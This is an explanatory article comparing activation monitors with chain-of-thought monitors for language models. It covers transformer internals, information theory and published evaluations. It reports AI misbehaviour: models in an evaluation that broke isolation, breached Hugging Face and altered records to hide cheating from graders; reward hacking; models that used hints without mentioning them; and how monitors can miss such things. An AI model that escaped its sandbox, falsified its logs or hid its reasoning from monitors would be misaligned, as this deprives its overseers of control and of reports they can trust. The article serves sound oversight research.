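# Monitoring a language model's internal states or its text: what each reveals and what each costs to read

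## What can an overseer of a language model read?

A language model is a computer program that continues a prompt by computing with long lists of numbers and producing text a piece at a time. Monitoring a model means checking its runs, live or afterwards, for behaviour that its developers would want to stop, such as helping with a cyberattack or lying to a user. An overseer can read the prompt and the output, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. An overseer who runs the model on their own machines can also read the numbers it computes with.

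Developers monitor both a model's text and the numbers it computes internally. They commonly use a second language model to check conversations for harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has also put small detectors that work on the internal numbers into its public Gemini models. Researchers disagree about how much these numbers add to what a careful reader could learn from the text. To follow that disagreement, you need a rough idea of where the numbers come from.

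### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to one running list of numbers. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

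Software first cuts a prompt, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), an interpretability paper that experiments on it. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector that is here a list of 4,096 numbers. The embedding for "is" would be the same in any other sentence, so at this point it contains no information about gold.

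The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in material from earlier tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the head's output. This is how something about "gold" and "symbol" can reach the position of "is". The feed-forward block then works on that one position by itself. The layer adds both results to what it received:

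new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues note that what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The numbers a model computes at one layer for one token are its activations, and its internal state is all the activations from a run.

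Each position in the input can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. This makes it a natural place to look for anything that depends on the entire prompt.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, a step called unembedding. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, so it may not draw the right one, "Au".

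The new token enters at the first layer and the process repeats. The model does not recompute the earlier positions, because it has kept some of its work in a cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) defines this cache as the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer. The cache leaves out old queries because, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, only the current token's query enters the attention formula. The cache takes up more memory as the conversation grows. Ordinary serving software has no use for a token's residual-stream vectors once the model has processed that token, so a monitor that needs them has to save them as they are computed or have the model compute them again.

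A language model passes the results of its computation at one position to the next through the output token and the cache. The token is one of 128,256 possibilities. The residual stream at that position, counted once after each of the 32 layers, contains 131,072 numbers, though how much information they carry is harder to determine.

The only random step in generating text is the sampling of each token, and the transcript records the result. Someone who has the model's weights, the fixed parameters that training produced, can therefore run the same tokens through the model again and recover its internal state, apart from small numerical differences. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, rebuilt the cache this way because it was easier to program, and their monitors did about as well on the rebuilt cache as on the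 live one. The model computes its internal state from the text and its weights, so the state is not a separate record of the run.

Newer models depart from this layout in ways that affect monitoring. V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) has 43 layers that each take in 4,096 numbers per token, but its residual stream is four times that wide. Most of its layers also compress the cache, keeping one long-term entry for every 4 tokens or for every 128. An overseer who looks there for what the model stored at one early token will find it blended with information from neighbouring tokens.

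### Where a monitor can read

The text an overseer can read includes the prompt, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), the actions the model takes through software tools, and the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, both with downloadable weights, that label each message they write with a channel: "analysis" for the chain of thought, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for what the user sees. OpenAI also tells deployers to remove the reasoning of past turns as a conversation continues, so an overseer who wants that reasoning later has to save it before it is removed.

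A monitor of the model's internal states can read residual-stream vectors from one or more layers, the contents of the cache, or just the output probabilities. The output probabilities are the smallest part of the state, but they still contain information that the text lacks, since a model that gives an answer with 51% probability can produce the same transcript as one that gives it with 99% probability.

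A text monitor is a person or model that judges a run by reading its text. Kramár and colleagues use a typical automated version, in which a language model receives a fixed instruction followed by the text to be checked and returns a verdict. An activation monitor is any detector that takes activations as its input. The most common type is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as "deceptive". The simplest probe multiplies each number in each token's activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and averages these sums over the tokens. It takes very little extra compute to run because the model already computes the activations.

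An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. A person or another model can read its descriptions much as they would read a transcript. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an activation verbaliser in 2026.

Oldfield and colleagues built another type of monitor, which reads the cache. They attach a small set of extra trainable weights to the model and leave them switched off during the conversation. Afterwards they switch the weights on, add a yes-or-no question about what just happened, and have the modified model answer it while attending to the stored keys and values. To test whether such a monitor can detect something absent from the text, they added a random vector, with either a plus or a minus sign, to the residual stream in runs of Qwen3-14B. The sign couldn't be inferred from the text, but the monitor learned to identify it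 once the added vector was large enough.

### How to score a monitor

Most monitors output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores nine runs on a scale from 0 to 100. Four of the runs are bad, with scores of 90, 80, 60 and 30. Five are harmless, with scores of 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

| Alarm above | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
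|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

The monitor's detection rate is the share of bad runs it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. At a threshold of 50, these are 75% and 20%. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more harmless ones.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores the monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad run gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The example has 20 such pairs, and the bad run scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. The three exceptions, with the bad run's score first, are 60 against 70, 30 against 70, and 30 against 40. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

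Oldfield and colleagues tested how well monitors could detect whether a planted influence, such as a hint from the user, had changed a model's answer to a question with two possible answers. Using only the gap between the model's scores for the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 across four models. Monitors that used the whole cache did only slightly better on this task, reaching 0.96 to 0.98.

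AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can overstate how useful a monitor would be on ordinary traffic, where bad runs are rare. If a service has a million harmless conversations a day and a hundred bad ones, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Two monitors with the same AUROC can also have quite different detection rates at the very low false-positive rates that such a service needs. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their thresholds to minimise a weighted mix of missed detections and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on unrelated, harmless requests.

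### More in the state, easier in the text

Reading a model's internal states can reveal information that the model uses but never writes down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a safety test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its internal states showed signs of that suspicion 16% of the time. This figure should be treated with some caution because Anthropic also found that the verbaliser sometimes invents details, and a false description of the model's reasoning is hard to check.

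In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without verbalising it. One piece of evidence is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows whether activation monitors can catch the problems that text monitors miss.

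In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI argues more generally that a model probably needs some internal representation of the truth it is concealing to deceive strategically, for instance only when it is unlikely to get caught. A detector could in principle find that representation. As an illustration, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having this goal. The model denied it convincingly when a text monitor questioned it. The illustration is weaker than it looks because the word appears in the answers, and someone who compared enough of them might well notice the pattern.

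Text has the advantage that people can read it, as can any capable language model without special training. Activations are rich in information, but "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The FAR.AI team concedes that decoding can lose information and that probes may transfer worse to new situations, because a text monitor built on a language model has broad knowledge of the world that a newly trained probe lacks.

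*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as one that receives the prompt and the written reasoning, and an activation monitor as one that also receives the model's internal state. Under these definitions, the best possible activation monitor can never do worse than the best possible chain-of-thought monitor, because it could ignore the internal state. But nobody has the best possible monitor of either type. In practice, the choice is often between a weighted sum over one layer's activations and a large language model that reads the whole transcript, and the definitions don't determine which of those performs better.

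Several researchers now doubt that access to activations helps as much as its advocates hope. Oldfield and colleagues point to recent studies in which predictors that used activations did not consistently outperform those that used only text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work showing that the conversation transcript alone is enough to solve the existing tests for verbalisers. Under that paper's definitions, a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that is in the activations but not in the input, such as a secret fine-tuned into the model's weights.

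## How much more information does the internal state hold than the text?

A common argument for reading internal states compares how many bits a token and a vector can carry. A choice among 2^n options carries at most n bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) carries at most 17 bits. A residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much.

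Versions of this calculation are common in writing about latent reasoning, in which a model passes its reasoning forward as vectors. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a state of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, conclude that forcing continuous reasoning into a fixed vocabulary inevitably loses information.

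*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives general formulas for the two capacities:

capacity of n tokens = n × log₂(vocabulary size)

capacity of m vectors = m × d × log₂(B)

Here d is the number of coordinates in each vector that effectively carry information, and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart on each coordinate. Noise and rounding lower both, so 16 bits per number is a high estimate. But even if a reader could distinguish only two values on each of the 4,096 coordinates, a vector could carry 4,096 bits, or 241 times as much as a token.

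One reply is that a discrete vocabulary makes information more reliable. The essay *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues that choosing a token removes small amounts of noise and makes larger errors identifiable, so a model can correct them. This reliability mostly affects how well a model can reason. For an overseer, the problem with the calculation is that it compares how much information the internal state and the text could hold, not what information they do hold.

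### How much of the capacity models use

A disk full of zeros has the same capacity as a disk full of books. Text also carries much less information than it could. In the three-token example from the previous section, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the token carries an average of 1.2 bits to someone who knows the probabilities. When a model is almost certain to write "Au", that token carries almost no information.

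*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) measured how inefficient natural language can be for storing an agent's memory. On its benchmark, the theoretical minimum was 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. Natural-language notes took about 20 tokens for each component of what the agent had to remember. A compact code roughly halved this, but the model reading it made more mistakes.

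Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement for vectors in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model and trained one input vector per text until the model could reproduce the text from that vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy. On passages from books, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits on average. This is only 7% of the vector's nominal 65,536 bits, but nearly 290 times what one token can carry. Random strings of words gave a similar number of bits, so the model's knowledge of English doesn't explain the result. Because these vectors came from a deliberate search, they show how much a model can read out of one vector but give little evidence of how much an ordinary run puts into one.

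*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy, or average information content, of the hidden states that a small Llama model computed for 262,144 sentences in ordinary runs. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. This suggests that each layer can hold only a limited amount of information about the text so far. The estimate relies on an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the states, so it would exclude any information the autoencoder failed to capture.

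An overseer who knew exactly how much information a vector holds still wouldn't know how much they could learn from reading it, because much of that information may be about the prompt, which they can already read.

### What the emitted word leaves out

Information theory has a precise way to ask how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose an overseer wants to know Y, and can observe Z. The mutual information between them is the average number of bits by which observing Z reduces the overseer's uncertainty about Y:

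I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average of −log₂ of the probability of each outcome. H(Y | Z) is the entropy that remains after observing Z. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when someone does a calculation f on Z:

I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

No calculation on Z can increase the information Z contains about Y, even if it uses random draws, provided the draws are unrelated to Y.

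The software draws each token from probabilities that depend only on the final vector. The token therefore can't reveal more about the model's computation than that vector does, and it usually reveals much less. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, points out that a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or ambiguity about which is right, and that this information disappears when the model outputs a word.

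Suppose a model has to answer whether a file is "safe" or "unsafe" to open. Half of the files are close calls, where the model gives "safe" a probability of 55% and "unsafe" 45%. The other half are clear cases, where it gives "safe" 99% and "unsafe" 1%. The overseer sees one answer and wants to know whether the file was a close call.

| What the overseer observes | Chance that it was a close call |
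|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The word "safe" | 36% |
| The word "unsafe" | 98% |
| A gap of 0.2 between the model's two scores | 100% |
| A gap of 4.6 between the model's two scores | 0% |

The overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Since "safe" is the answer 77% of the time, the word removes only 0.24 bits on average. The overseer can calculate the scores from the final vector, so the vector removes the whole bit.

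The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes information being lost first when the model compresses the residual stream into a probability distribution over tokens, and again when it samples one token. Nearly all of the loss comes from sampling. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the model computes 128,256 scores from 4,096 numbers, and someone who had the exact scores could in general recover those numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the output probabilities almost surely identify the whole prompt, if the arithmetic is exact.

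This loss affects the reader of the transcript more than it affects the model. An ordinary transformer also has its cache, so it can carry forward more than 17 bits per token.

### Why a full transcript leaves nothing to add

The data-processing inequality also applies to the start of the computation. Let X be the full transcript, including everything the model received and everything it wrote. Since an ordinary transformer's internal state Z follows from X and the weights, Z is a function of X for any given model, and

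I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

for any Y that the overseer might care about. To someone who already has X and the weights, and who has unlimited computing power, Z adds exactly zero bits.

Someone with the transcript and the model's weights can recompute its internal state, including things the model never wrote down. If Claude did suspect a test in Anthropic's coding experiment, for example, they could have computed that suspicion. Recomputing the state takes a limited amount of computing power, but working out everything the state implies might take an unlimited amount.

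BERT is an early transformer that turns sentences into vectors. Researchers had been training probes on these vectors to measure how much information about grammar they contained. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, and concluded that searching them for extra syntax makes no sense.

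Pimentel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT's vectors gave slightly worse results in six languages, by 4.2% in Turkish, even though in theory they can't be the worse source because they identify the word. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data. They called on others in the field to define "ease of extraction" instead of counting information.

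### Recovering the prompt from a hidden state

The proof about BERT had to assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, meaning that the function from sentences to vectors is injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost surely holds for the kind of transformer that generates text. Their theorem applies even to the final vector at the last position alone.

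The proof treats the distance between the last vectors of any two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a typical transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that separates the two prompts. Training begins from random weights, which therefore fall outside the small set, and they show that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes never moves the weights into it. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

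They also looked for collisions directly and found none in about 5 billion pairwise comparisons per model among 100,000 prompts. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting as identical was 0.000001.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. With 16-bit numbers it fails for long prompts, and the bandwidth calculation gives the length at which it fails. A 65,536-bit vector has enough possible values for every prompt of up to 3,855 tokens to have a different one. There are more prompts of 3,856 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must have the same vector. The full state avoids this limit because it grows with the prompt.

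von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how close real models come to failing. In Llama-3 and Qwen models, sampled prompts never collided at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also moved closer together, relative to how much their text differed, as prompts got longer.

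Injectivity means that the prompt can in principle be recovered, and Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers it one token at a time from left to right. At each position, SIPIT adds candidate tokens to the part of the prompt it has already recovered, runs the model on each, and keeps the token whose state matches the observed state. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with no errors, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the states at every position in a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the state at the last position alone to future work.

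In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on the same model. At its most thorough setting, the search recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly but took 27.5 seconds per token. The errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. A developer who stores activations for monitoring is therefore in effect storing users' conversations, and has to protect the activations as carefully as the text.

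For an overseer who already has the text, injectivity adds no information. It means that the state holds exactly as much information as the text, rather than at most as much. It also rules out one explanation for a failed probe, since the state can't have lost the information the probe was looking for. But it doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a table that assigns every sentence its own whole number. The table is also injective, and its numbers contain as much mutual information about grammar as BERT's vectors do, but nobody would call them a useful representation of a sentence.

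### When the state contains something the monitor's text lacks

The zero-bit result requires a monitor that has everything that went into the computation. Many monitors don't.

Some text monitors cannot see the whole prompt. A company may keep its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) from an outside auditor, or software may have deleted the reasoning from earlier turns before the monitor runs. A monitor that sees only the final answer is missing much more. The model's internal state still depends on the missing text, so it can reveal something about that text.

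The state may also have changed during the run for reasons that no transcript records. For example, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream. Replaying the tokens wouldn't have revealed the vector's sign, because a replay leaves the vector out. This case is rather artificial, but developers do sometimes add vectors to a model's activations to steer its behaviour.

Finally, most text monitors are separate language models without access to the weights of the model they check, which matters if fine-tuning has put a secret or a goal in those weights. Models that reason in vectors instead of words leave less text to read, but the inequality still applies because their vectors are determined by the prompt and the weights, unless the method adds randomness.

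Outside these cases, activations contain no more information than the text in the Shannon sense, though one can defend the claim that the information is easier to extract from activations.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this claim into something measurable. They replace the all-powerful observer with one who can use only a certain set of prediction methods, V. The set might contain every weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, or everything that a particular language model can infer from a page of text. Each method f in V takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible outcome y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average score of the best method available:

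H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V

The usable information that X provides about Y is the improvement over the best guess without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and a calculation can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with messages encrypted under RSA, a widely used cipher, when the public key is known. The encrypted and plain versions determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information.

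A transformer's layers can do the same for a monitor. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when exactly one of two phrases appears in the prompt. Each phrase appears in half of all prompts, independently of the other. The monitor is a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

| Input to the monitor | Shannon information about the backdoor | Usable information |
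|---|---|---|
| Whether each phrase appears | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, plus a number the model has computed that is 1 if exactly one phrase appears and 0 otherwise | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The answer depends on whether exactly one of the two phrases appears, so a classifier can't predict it better than chance by giving each phrase a weight. Raising the probability when the first phrase appears is right only half the time, and the same is true of the second. If the model has already computed whether exactly one phrase appears and stored the result as a number in some layer, the classifier only has to read that number.

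The activation monitor does better in this example because both monitors are equally simple. A language model reading the prompt could detect the two phrases and, if it had the rule, work out the answer. A probe and a language model have different sets V, and no theorem establishes which can get more usable information. Computation also doesn't always make information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it but low usable information.

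The amount of training data also matters. Xu and colleagues define usable information by the best method in V, but someone training a probe has to find that method from examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) develops a version of the measure for an observer who has seen only limited data. Under this version, information can be negative, because an observer who learns the wrong lesson from a few examples predicts worse than one who ignores the signal. In the paper's grammar experiments, high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's had negative information when training data was very scarce, but scored highest when English data was plentiful. Developers usually have few real examples of serious misbehaviour, so a probe for it may be closer to the scarce-data case.

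For an overseer who already has a text monitor, the relevant quantity is what the activations add to it. Hewitt and colleagues give a way to measure this:

I_V(activations → Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline and activations)

Researchers compare a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on both the baseline and the activations. This can give a different answer from testing each source separately. In ELMo, an older language model, part-of-speech information seemed to fall from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two upper layers when the researchers subtracted a baseline probe's score. When they gave the probe the baseline as an input instead, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline was in information that the baseline already provided. Similarly, an activation monitor that detects only the cases a text monitor misses would look weak when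 tested alone but would still be useful alongside the text monitor.

In the close-call example, the gap of 0.2 is a difference between two weighted sums of the numbers in the final vector, so even the simplest probe can read it. The prompt also determines the gap, but a text monitor without the weights would have to guess it from how difficult the question looks. It could instead ask the model the same question 20 times. The model would answer "safe" about 11 times in a close call and nearly every time in a clear case, so the monitor could tell the two apart, but it would need 20 runs to do so. Oldfield and colleagues found that the score gap does almost as well as the whole cache, which suggests that a few easily read numbers can provide much of the benefit, at least for questions with two possible answers.

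## When is the written reasoning enough, and when does it leave things out?

A text monitor covers only the part of a model's computation that the model writes out as text. On long problems this part has to be large, because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through words

In a model with 32 layers, attention lets a token draw on earlier positions, but only on what they had computed before reaching the same layer. If layer 20 produces a result at an early position, only layers 21 to 32 can use it at later positions. Each time the model uses an earlier result, it has fewer layers left to work with, so no chain of dependent steps can run through more than 32 layers, however long the prompt is.

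Writing a token gets around this limit, since the token reflects the work of layer 32 and goes back in at layer 1. Suppose a problem has 100 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and the model can do one step per layer. It needs four passes to finish, and has to write down its progress after each of the first three. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it could run up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

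*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI developers, argues for text monitoring on the grounds that any information the model needs back at layer 1 must pass through tokens, all of which the overseer can read. Each token carries at most 17 bits. This small capacity leaves much out of the text, but it also helps the overseer by limiting what the model can pass back to layer 1.

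The architecture guarantees that the information is somewhere in the tokens, but whether people can understand it is an empirical question. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be understandable by default because models learn from human text during pretraining and then tend to use their written reasoning much as people use language.

A model might reason in writing out of necessity, because the task is too hard to do otherwise, or out of propensity, because it tends to write its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A monitor that relies on necessity is hard to evade, because a model that stopped writing would also fail at the task. Monitoring can still catch a lot when it relies on propensity, but a later model could lose the habit, for example if it learned that developers read its reasoning or if its training penalised long answers.

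Models often write down bad intentions openly. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. They attribute this openness to how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards good final answers and mostly leaves the chain of thought unscored, so training puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of this openness arises because models need to reason in text and how much because they merely tend to, which is the main uncertainty for an overseer who wants to know whether it will last.

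### How much a reader of the reasoning catches

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, of three kinds, that test how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. They are run in 24 test environments. Evaluators need to know the right answer to score the monitor, which is difficult when the question is why a model did something.

| Type of test | How the evaluators know the answer | What the monitor has to work out |
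|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change something in the model's situation and observe that its behaviour changes | Whether the change influenced the model |
| Process | Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would prove a result | Which way the model took |
| Outcome-property | They can measure something about the output reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

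The score, called G-mean², is in its basic form the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless runs it does not flag. A monitor with a 75% detection rate and a 20% false-positive rate would score 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. One that flagged every run would score 0, and one that flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. When OpenAI let the monitor reason for longer, its score also rose faster if it could read the chain of thought. This makes sense if the chain of thought contains evidence that a quick reading misses, while further study of the actions alone soon reveals nothing new.

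Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes, spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because more of its work appears in the text. However, using the smaller model takes more computing power for the same result or means accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the mid-sized models fell far from the trend.

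The one clear weak spot was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about flattering the user, where monitorability was very low. Agreeing with a user takes little reasoning, so the models may not have needed to write anything.

OpenAI tried to get more information from the models by asking follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original reasoning still in context. This helped, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and monitors that saw only the model's reply gained less. So a model may answer evasively but reveal the relevant fact in the reasoning before its answer. Some of what the first transcript leaves out can also be recovered as text, though this requires running the model again. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

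All of these tests use behaviour that developers know how to provoke and check. OpenAI acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested, and that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Instead, they found security holes in a shared software service, used it as a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

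OpenAI had monitors for written reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The intrusion began on July 11, and the alert that eventually led OpenAI to it came on July 19. By that account, the monitor would have alerted OpenAI at least nine days earlier than its other defences did.

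The reasoning OpenAI has published makes this believable. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then talked itself out of these concerns. Others wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and refused to take part. The models also tried to erase or falsify parts of their records to hide their cheating from an automated grader. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" about these attempts in their chain of thought.

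I would still be careful about how much weight this can bear.

OpenAI tested the monitor after the incident, and had already used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Its post gives no false-alarm rate. The incident was also well suited to text monitoring, because the agents most involved used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and long reasoning gives a reader the most evidence.

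The incident also doesn't show that a monitor needed the reasoning. In OpenAI's "auto-review" system, a second model reviews the actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on a sample of the runs, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. A security tool had already raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

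A text monitor also depends on getting its text from somewhere the model can't edit, as the attempts to falsify records show. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post that argues for reading internal states, cites a less reassuring finding from the outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts available to the investigation, though all the changes were small. The two findings may concern different copies of the records.

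Henry also points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and according to METR, OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. Only someone who can use the weights can replay a transcript to recover the internal state, so the investigators had just the text.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

The best-known evidence that written reasoning leaves things out comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured that answer, while others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

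The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the prompt included the hint. The hint very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the troubling hints, the rates fell to 20% and 29%.

When Claude left the hint out, its reasoning was longer on average than when it mentioned the hint, so lack of space wasn't the reason. The longer reasoning often included an elaborate argument for the answer. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI compared a model at different levels of effort, and within one level a long chain of thought can be a rationalisation.

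Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in environments where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. In those five, an overseer reading the reasoning would have seen almost no direct sign that the models were exploiting the hints.

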